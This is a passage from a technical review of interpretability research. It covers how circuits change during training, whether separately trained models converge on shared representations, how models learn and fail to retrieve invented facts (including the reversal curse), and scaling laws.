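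This problem is unlikely to affect estimates of when induction heads form much, because researchers can read attention patterns without going through the output layer. Estimates of when in-context learning improves are less reliable, because they are based on the loss, which depends on the output layer.

### Changing parts, stable behaviour

Parts of a mechanism can also change without visibly affecting the output. Tigges and colleagues followed the circuit that Pythia models use to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from that name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary". Copy-suppression heads also lower the score of the repeated name.

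In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, yet the model still solved the task. Another task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Successor heads help by raising the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main successor head lost this role late in training, just as a head in layer 11 took on more of it. Ge and colleagues saw similar turnover among features for verb agreement, where three features were each in turn the largest contributor.

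Tigges and colleagues tested whether the method had changed along with the heads by measuring how much of the model's performance on the John-and-Mary task depended on each step. They took these measurements at successive checkpoints in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. The shares stayed high and fairly steady after the circuit had formed. The last step generally accounted for more than 70 per cent of the effect, even as the individual heads involved changed.

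A description of the method can therefore stay correct after a list of the heads involved is out of date. Someone who monitored head 6 in layer 4 to see how the model chooses names would have lost the signal at 30 billion tokens, and the change would not have been visible in the model's answers. The evidence for stable methods comes from one simple task in one family of models, and harder tasks may allow more than one solution.

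Redundancy may explain how the parts can change with little effect on performance. Singh and colleagues found that their small transformers formed several induction heads although one was enough. Disabling the strongest reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the others compensated. Tigges and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in Pythia, but they did not identify how one head takes over from another.

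## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same representations

During a single training run of Pythia, one attention head took over another's function while the model's method stayed much the same. A second run from a different random start might produce the same method using other heads, or a different method. If the data and the task determine the representation, researchers can study one model, or perhaps only its training data, and apply the results to others, whereas if chance determines it, they have to examine every new model from scratch. Simon and colleagues list behaviours that recur across different systems as one of five reasons to expect a theory of deep learning.

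### Repeating a training run

The simplest test changes only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports nine additional training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed set both the starting weights and the order of the training data. The paper compares the runs' test scores, the information about language that probes could read from their activations, and their phases of training. Most runs were nearly the same in all three respects, but a few became unstable and diverged from the rest.

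All these runs used the same architecture and dataset, and the models were small. Two runs with similar scores and probe results may also still encode a concept differently. This is hard to check by comparing lists of features, because sparse autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds learn different dictionaries.

### Comparing similarities

Researchers cannot compare activations number by number either. Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, and the fifth neuron in one has no particular connection with the fifth in the other. Instead, they measure how similar the activations for each pair of items are within each network, then check whether the networks agree. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes this as measuring "the similarity of similarities". Here are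 three invented networks, with the cosine between the activations for each pair:

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary and salmon | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Salmon and oak | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Canary and oak | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The salmon's nearest neighbour is the canary in networks A and B, but the oak in network C. In all three networks, the canary and the oak each have the salmon as their nearest neighbour.

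The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only this kind of information. It is the fraction of an item's *k* nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its *k* nearest in the other, averaged over all items. With *k* = 1, A and B score 1, even though B places the oak much further from the animals. A and C score 2/3. For two unrelated networks and *n* items, the expected score is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

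Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, also takes account of how large the similarities are:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²).

K_ij is the dot product of the first network's activations for items *i* and *j*, after subtracting that network's average activations. L_ij is the same quantity for the second network. CKA is 1 if the matrices K and L are proportional.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

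*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, images and text are two sets of shadows of the same world.

Some of their evidence came from earlier work on stitching, in which researchers use a simple trained connection to feed the activations from an early layer of one network into a later layer of another. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi showed in 2015 that this works for image networks trained on different datasets. Stitching is a stronger test than a similarity score because the second network has to use the first one's activations.

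Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by measuring how far they agreed on the ten nearest neighbours of each photograph in a set of 1,000. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks were more similar to one another. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks of one design, trained on different image collections, some of them synthetic. Part of the trend may therefore reflect how realistic a model's training images were.

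For the main experiment, the researchers gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely a caption's nearest neighbours in that model matched the corresponding picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. This is far above chance but far below the maximum of 1, and the researchers left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference. They had chosen the neighbour score after CKA showed only a very weak trend, arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

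### Reasons to expect agreement

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations suit a model that must solve more tasks, larger models are more likely to reach the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved a result for an idealised world of separate events, in which a camera and a writer each record every event in their own code, with exactly one symbol per event. Two events then occur together equally often in the pictures and in the text. A model that learns pointwise mutual information, as word2vec does, therefore learns the same dot products between representations from either source, up to a constant.

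Huh and colleagues compared how colours are represented in images and in text. Arranging colours by how often they occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs gave a layout similar to that of human colour perception, and so did a language model's activations for 20 colour words. Most things do not translate this well between images and text. They mention the experience of a total solar eclipse, which words cannot fully convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to put in a picture.

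In *When Representations Align* (2024), van Rossem and Saxe explained why networks with different architectures might agree when they train on the same data. They treat a network as a flexible encoder, which turns inputs into hidden activations, followed by a flexible decoder. A simplified version of the argument needs only two inputs, a distance *x* apart, whose correct outputs are a distance *y* apart. If the encoder multiplies the distance by *c* and the decoder multiplies it by *d*, the network is right when cdx = y. From a small random start, *c* and *d* grow about equally, as in the two-layer linear network, so both end at √(y/x). The distance between the hidden activations is then

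cx = √(xy).

The architecture affects only a constant factor shared by all pairs, so it does not change which items are relatively close. This prediction fails in lazy training. The theory also covers only two inputs at a time, but in real training many inputs affect one another.

### Translation without a dictionary

If two models arrange sentences in the same pattern, it should be possible to match the patterns without knowing which points represent the same sentence. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for models that turn each text into a single vector. They trained a translator on vectors from two models, using no text that both models had processed. The training made the translator's output hard to distinguish from the second model's real vectors, and made translating a vector there and back return the original. For the best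 pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's own vectors for the same texts.

This would be impossible if chance determined the arrangement. But the models had similar purposes and learned from similar kinds of text, so the result is weaker evidence about models trained on different kinds of data.

### What inflates the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can appear more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width. For two unrelated sets of *n* random vectors with *d* numbers each, the similarity score CKA is about d/(n + d) rather than zero, which comes to 0.8 for 1,024 vectors of 4,096 numbers. Another reason is depth, because researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers. Two models with 24 and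 32 layers have 768 pairs, and having more pairs raises the best score expected by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recomputed the best score each time. If τ is the level that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, a real score *s* becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. For example, with τ = 0.5, a CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

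They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between the neighbour score and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them, like networks A and B above. They think this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refutes it.

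That conclusion is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend in CKA, so wider convergence remains possible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that one measure compares which items are neighbours while the other compares the sizes of similarities, so a difference between their results does not by itself show a difference between local and global structure.

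Architecture can also make networks' representations similar before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, and interprets this as a sign that learning makes models more different. CKA may instead be a poor measure of similarity here. In either case, a high CKA between trained models is not evidence that training made them similar.

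### Larger collections of pictures

The neighbour score can overstate how similar two models are when the set of pictures is small. Among only 1,024 pictures, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because the set contains only one other vehicle. Among millions, its nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in a language model.

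Koepke, Zverev and colleagues therefore enlarged the collection in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). Between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score for ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicate pictures that the researchers had failed to filter out. Ten neighbours among 15 million is a strict test, but pairs of models that processed the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, the score for pictures and text also stayed stable as the collection grew. The original experiment had used almost exactly that proportion, so it measured agreement about broad groups.

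Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend levelled off in newer language models on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. When they used Wikipedia captions, the similarity of 21 language models to a vision model had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With careful descriptions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Similarity was not significantly related to scores on mathematical word problems.

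With good captions, the neighbour scores rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. This restores the trend but leaves open the objection about larger collections, because Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items.

The disagreement is partly about whether the similarities or the differences between models are more worth explaining. Phillip Isola, the original paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that the issue was far from settled but that the similarities have more explanatory power. Alexei Efros, who advised three of the paper's four authors and later co-wrote the critique with Koepke, replied that people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), a follow-up that Isola also worked on, found that prompts about seeing or hearing often moved a language model's activations closer to those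 of a model trained on images or sound, but moved them further away for some captions. The similarity between two models therefore depends on the prompt as well as on their weights.

### What the models share

Koepke and colleagues investigated where representations of pictures and text diverge, using 500-word descriptions of photographs from 1,000 categories. They ranked all pairs of photographs by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. When they kept only the three strongest modes of each representation, the rankings from the vision and language models had a correlation of 0.75. Adding the weaker modes reduced it to 0.55.

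Models of the same kind agree on the weaker modes, so these modes are not noise. Six language models from different families ranked the photographs within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The data thus seem to determine much of the fine arrangement too, but images and text lead to different arrangements. Longer captions stopped helping after 100 to 250 words, so missing detail does not explain the whole gap.

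Koepke and colleagues describe the representations as sharing categories but differing in fine structure, though one of their results does not fully fit this description. Within single categories, agreement between pictures and text reached 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement between vision models, but for the ranking of all pairs it reached only 51 to 58 per cent. Some of the disagreement must therefore concern how items from different categories relate to each other.

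Even where models agree, the agreement may come from the data rather than from the world the data describe. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but points out that, in the proof about the idealised world, models converge to a co-occurrence statistic, and that nothing in the mathematics makes this statistic a picture of reality. A small comparison of four language models, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), supports this reading. Three grouped words on the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that look different. The three models that read text from left to right were also more similar to one another by CKA, whichever organisation had trained them, than to the fourth, which has a different architecture.

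### Two ways to add

Networks can arrange their representations similarly but calculate in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition and found two methods. Both place the numbers on circles, so comparing those representations would not have distinguished the two methods.

The clock method is the one described earlier, in which the network adds angles by multiplying cosines and sines. The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which only requires an average:

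½[(cos wa, sin wa) + (cos wb, sin wb)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the angle of the line gives the answer. But a midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the two numbers. Modulo 7, both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 equal 2. If the numbers go around the circle once, the midpoint for 1 and 1 is at distance 1, but the midpoint for 3 and 6 is at only 0.22, where the angle is hard to read. A second circle, which the numbers go around twice, places the midpoint for 3 and 6 at 0.90, where the angle is easier to read.

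Researchers could test which method a network used, because the score of the right answer should depend on the difference between the two numbers in the pizza method but not in the clock method. Transformers with ordinary attention behaved like clocks, and those whose attention gave every position the same weight behaved like pizzas. As they moved gradually from one design to the other, the networks switched abruptly between methods, and some combined several. The task was the same throughout, so the architecture also affected which method a network learned.

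The methods are more alike at some levels of description than at others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats both as versions of one procedure, in which groups of neurons with different frequencies each narrow down the answer. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing which version the network uses.

### Two ways to draw a skull

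*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same images. Each network draws an image by taking the coordinates of each pixel and returning its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the variants they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks of the same architecture to draw the same images.

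Because the only input is a position, each hidden neuron's activity can be displayed as a picture. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, these pictures showed orderly, largely symmetrical parts. Changing one weight opened and closed the mouth and left the rest of the face intact. The trained network drew an almost identical skull, but the pictures of its neurons showed irregular patches, and changing single weights distorted the image. The paper calls this representation fractured, because one regularity is spread over unconnected parts, and entangled, because properties that should be independent affect each other.

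The experiment shows that networks with very different internal organisation can produce the same output. It is weaker evidence about how much chance matters in ordinary training, because one network came from human-guided evolution and the other from gradient descent. Each trained network also had only one image to reproduce, so nothing rewarded it for learning about faces in general. The idea that large language models have the same flaw is still a hypothesis.

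A researcher can expect models trained on similar data to share the broad arrangement of concepts, and often much of the finer arrangement. Between image models and language models, a researcher can safely expect only the broad arrangement to match. A circuit found in one model is at best a hypothesis about another, and testing it requires intervening in the second model.

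## Training on invented facts

Two models can arrange concepts in the same way but differ in which facts they can state. When a model is trained on ordinary text, it is hard to tell which sentences it learned a fact from, because the same fact, or even the test question, may appear elsewhere in the training data. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model on text about invented people or facts. They control how often each fact appears, in what wording and in what order, and then test which questions the model can answer.

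### One wording or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. Each had a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, plus the city where the employer has its headquarters. Each person's biography had six sentences, one for each fact. They trained small transformers from scratch on everyone's biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested whether the models could answer the same kinds of question about the other half, whose facts had appeared only in biographies.

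When each person had a single biography, with the six facts always in the same order, the models learned the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. Using a larger model and repeating each biography 1,350 times did not help, but varying the text did.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
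| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li fitted probes to the activations at several points in a biography to find out what the variety had changed inside the models. In models trained on one fixed biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. In models trained on five shuffled wordings, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them, when the model had processed little more than the person's name.

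The fixed order allows a shortcut. The employer comes fifth, so a model can predict it from everything before it. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities make 13.4 million combinations, so these two facts alone almost always identify one person among 100,000. The model can learn that someone born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton works for Meta without connecting the employer to the name. A question contains only the name, so the shortcut does not help answer it. Shuffling the sentences removes the shortcut, because the employer may now come first. The birth date always came straight after the name in the fixed biographies, and it was the only fact that models trained on them could often retrieve, with 33 per cent accuracy.

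Because the researchers changed only the training text, this is strong evidence that variety makes facts retrievable. The explanation of what happens inside the model is less certain. The accuracy of probes that received only a name closely tracked the accuracy of the model's answers, but this correlation doesn't show that changing the activations would change the answers.

Rewording some facts can help a model recall others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although their own biographies had not changed. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. Varied examples of one kind of text thus seem to lead the model to attach facts to names throughout that kind of text. Mixing questions into the training data from the start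 also gave high accuracy, 86.6 per cent, even with only one biography per person.

### About two bits per weight

Because the facts are random, one can count exactly how much information they contain. Choosing one employer out of 263 takes log₂ 263, or about 8 bits. The full count for one person, leaving out the name, is

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits.

The factors are the numbers of possible birth dates, birth cities, universities, fields of study and employers, and a factor of two for the randomly chosen pronoun. The employer's city adds no information because it follows from the employer. A model's predictions show roughly how many of these bits it has stored. If it gives the right employer a probability of one half, it has stored seven of the employer's eight bits.

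In *Physics of Language Models*, a later paper in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) applied this measure to models of many sizes, trained on facts about up to 20 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, though not in the same words, the models stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a network with 100 million weights can hold the facts about roughly 4.2 million people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per weight.

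The figure of 2 bits held for different depths, widths and architectures, even for transformers without feed-forward layers. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce it, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7. When the training text had seven uninformative tokens for every useful one, the capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20, but for facts with 1,000 exposures by a factor of only 1.3. Starting every useful passage with a special marker, much as a web page comes with the name of its site, reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2.

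Later measurements with other methods gave higher numbers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of transformers on random data, which contain no patterns to generalise from, and estimated a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight. *Linger and Lose* (2026) compared two measures on the same models, which had learned about invented people. For models with 16-bit weights, an estimate in the style of Morris and colleagues gave 2.5 to 3.3 bits per weight, 1.55 to 2.13 times as much as a measure based on six chosen facts per person. Part of the difference arises because the first measure also counts whatever else the model has stored about each person. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter for a model with 1.5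 billion weights stored at least 2.00 bits per adapter weight.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the earlier estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits and uses factual capacity to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. Converting bits into real knowledge is much harder. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites another estimate, that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion weights and 100 passes through the data. Capacity limits how much a model can store, but which facts it stores depends on how often and in what form they appear.

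### The plateau before facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed the learning of such biographies over time. Their model never saw the same biography twice, and they tested it on wordings it had not seen for that person. It first learned which answers exist, such as the possible employers, and how common each one was overall. Its loss then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that knows nothing about individuals. It began to connect people with their facts only after this plateau. Doubling the number of people nearly doubled the plateau's length.

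During the plateau, the model develops a circuit for recall. Earlier research had found that such a circuit works in three steps:

- Early attention gathers the parts of a name at the name's last token.
- The feed-forward layers work like a lookup table and add what the weights contain about that person.
- Later attention copies the requested fact to the position where the model has to predict it.

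Backpropagation sends errors backward along the same connections. So before the third step has formed, an error in predicting someone's employer mostly changes how the model processes other words, and little of the error reaches the person's name.

To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints of one model, then trained a second from scratch while forcing it to use the attention patterns from a checkpoint. When those patterns came from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained network, because the model at first attends to the words that indicate the type of fact, such as "works for", and too little to the name. The experiment intervenes in training itself, like the clamping experiments on induction heads, so it is good evidence that the missing attention patterns cause the delay.

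The model uses the same circuit for everyone, so it can develop that circuit on a few people who appear often. The researchers made the frequency of the *i*-th most common person proportional to i^(−α). With α = 0 everyone is equally common, and with α = 1 the first person appears 1,000 times as often as the thousandth. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, but uneven data slowed the later phase because rare people took longer to learn. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards avoided much of this trade-off and left the model with more knowledge.

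The model that Zucchet and colleagues trained began giving confident wrong answers about people it had never encountered as soon as it started to learn facts about people in its data, though it was less confident about the unfamiliar people. This made it harder to teach the model new facts later. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Performance dropped further when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

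The attention patterns hardly changed during this collapse, so the circuit was still intact. A toy network with one hidden layer and no attention lost old facts in the same way. The researchers therefore think that new facts overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers.

### The reversal curse

A database can store the fact that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* as a single entry, and a user can then look up the work from the composer or the composer from the work. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model can learn one direction without the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts like this one, with 30 facts in each order and 30 wordings of each fact, and asked about them in both directions.

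| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the researchers reversed the order, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Larger models, more facts, and additional facts stated in both orders did not help. Rewording had made the biographies retrievable, but it failed here because every rewording kept the same order. Models could easily reverse a statement given in the prompt, so the failure lies in what training does to the weights.

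Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation in which training on "A is B" reduces the loss by making B more probable after A. This changes how the model processes A, but the model doesn't have to predict A from B in that sentence. The biography experiments fit this account, since the model linked the facts to the name, which came first.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test of reversal needs a true inverse, because "a canary is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a canary. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the logic of a relation from the order of the names. They trained small models on invented families in which fathers had only sons. Given the training sentence "A is the father of B", the best models answered the question "Who is the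 son of A?" correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. This requires knowing that *father* and *son* are inverse relations, but A still comes before B. When the models had to start from B and produce A, accuracy dropped sharply, even though they had learned the inverse relation.

According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), the remedies all work by showing the model both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined a remedy that hides words in a copy of each sentence and trains the model to restore them. On invented celebrities, this raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 4B on reversed questions from near zero to 45 per cent. Accuracy fell back to zero if the training never hid the name that the model would later have to produce. The activations for the two directions also stayed far apart, and a linear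 probe found no consistent step from one to the other. The model seems to have stored each direction as a separate entry, although the test does not rule out a more complicated link. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached 50 per cent with a model of a billion weights by changing the training data.

The effect also appears with real facts. When Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 Wikipedia facts and found that they still had more trouble with reversed questions than with direct ones. Reasoning before answering helped most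 on reversed questions and rare facts.

Berglund and colleagues point out that large training sets may partly hide the effect, because they are likely to contain many facts in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the effect persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts appear only rarely. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. This may be because a model that sees the right name can check the fact in the direction it learned.

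### Facts that no document contains

Models can also state things that were never in their training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. One distance places the city on a large circle around Sydney, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third shows which of the two is correct. No single example contained enough information to identify the city, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it.

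The examples covered five cities, among them Paris and Tokyo, each identified only by a stand-in name, with 5,045 examples per city. The researchers trained ten models. Asked directly which city each name stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use this knowledge to pick a common food of the city from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, giving the right one a probability of 57 per cent. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, so the trained models had probably learned which city was meant during fine-tuning rather than inferring it while answering.

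Other tasks gave similar results. Some models were trained only on the outcomes of individual tosses of a coin that landed heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling these two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses, yet in 22 of 24 cases the probabilities that the models gave for the two answers revealed which coin they had been trained on. Other models were trained on pairs of inputs and outputs of simple functions, and could then write down the function and compute the input from the output. The researchers suggest that the reversal curse did not prevent this inversion because GPT-3.5 could already invert simple functions.

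A similar explanation may apply to the city. GPT-3.5 already had a representation of Paris that fits all the distances, and treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris would reduce the loss on thousands of examples at once. In the reversal experiments, learning the facts in reverse would not have reduced the loss on any example. This is an inference from the two results, since Treutlein and colleagues did not examine their models' internals.

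The training documents are therefore an unreliable guide to what a model can state. A model may fail to answer questions about a person even though its training data contains that person's biography word for word, and it may identify a city whose identity no document states. Someone who wants to know whether a model has a fact has to test the model with questions in several wordings and in both directions. Deleting every statement of a dangerous fact may leave enough hints for the model to reconstruct it, much as representations of the months still formed a circle after researchers had removed all the direct evidence for that arrangement.

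How serious this is depends on how much models can infer from messier data. Treutlein and colleagues used thousands of examples about each place and nothing else, and they still got poor results on some of the harder tasks. They thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could piece together dangerous knowledge this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and current models are far more capable than either.

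### How far invented facts resemble real ones

Invented biographies differ from ordinary text in ways that affect these results. Their facts are independent of one another, unlike real facts. Someone born in Lyon probably speaks French, so a model can store real facts in fewer bits than a simple count suggests, and can guess some it has not stored. The biographies also contain only six types of fact, and most of the models trained on them were small and had no earlier training. A large model already has a circuit for recall by the time it is trained on text about a new person. Zucchet and colleagues expect similar plateaus with natural text whenever a task needs a new circuit, but call this speculation.

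Two results suggest that the main finding about wording carries over to more natural text and to real facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write more natural biographies, adding celebrities still raised accuracy on the other people from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent. Calderon and colleagues found that models also store real facts that they cannot reliably retrieve. They counted a fact as stored if a model could complete it after reading the passage that precedes it in Wikipedia. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not reliably answer questions about 25 to 33 per cent of them. Among the strongest models, rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to be retrievable. This may be because popular facts appear in more wordings,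 as the celebrities' facts did. But popular facts also appear more often, and nobody outside the companies that trained the models can separate the two effects.

When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. The small models in the biography experiments did not reason first, so their near-total failures probably overstate how hard it is for a current model to recall a badly stored fact.

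## Forecasting what a model will learn

Experiments with invented facts reveal what a model has learned once training is over. A developer about to pay for a large training run needs to know earlier, and so does anyone worried about what the run will produce. One quantity is fairly easy to forecast. The average loss on new text falls smoothly as models grow, roughly following a power law,

L(N) − L∞ ∝ N^(−α),

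where N is the number of weights and L∞ is the part of the loss that no growth would remove. Similar scaling laws hold for data and computation, and Simon and colleagues list them among the simple empirical laws that a theory of deep learning can build on. In six Pythia models of increasing size, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so ten times as many weights reduced it by about 17 per cent.

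The loss does not indicate which abilities a larger model will have. The smaller GPT-3 models got almost nothing right on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, and scores rose sharply only at 13 billion weights.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way to reconcile the smooth average with the sudden abilities. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, such as a single fact or the skill of continuing a number sequence. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The share of examples that need the *k*-th quantum follows a power law,

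p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. Let the loss be *b* on examples whose quantum the model lacks and *a* on the others. After *n* quanta, the average loss is

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α),

which is again a power law. For example, let α be 1, *b* be 1 and *a* be 0, so that p_k is 0.608/k².

| Quanta learned | Average loss | Reduction from the next quantum |
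|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

Learning each quantum reduces the loss on its own examples from 1 to 0 in a single step. By the hundredth quantum, the resulting drop in the average loss is too small to notice.

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, *n* grows in proportion to the size of the network, which gives the scaling law for size. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples of each quantum to learn it. If that number is 100 and α is 1, a model learns about 78 quanta from a million examples and about 156 from four million. Under this theory, anyone who could estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text could forecast when a model will learn it.

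The researchers built a dataset to match these assumptions, with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on individual subtasks stayed level and then dropped, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. Networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. The order was noisier when the researchers varied the size of the network instead of the amount of data, possibly because the starting weights also influenced what each network learned.

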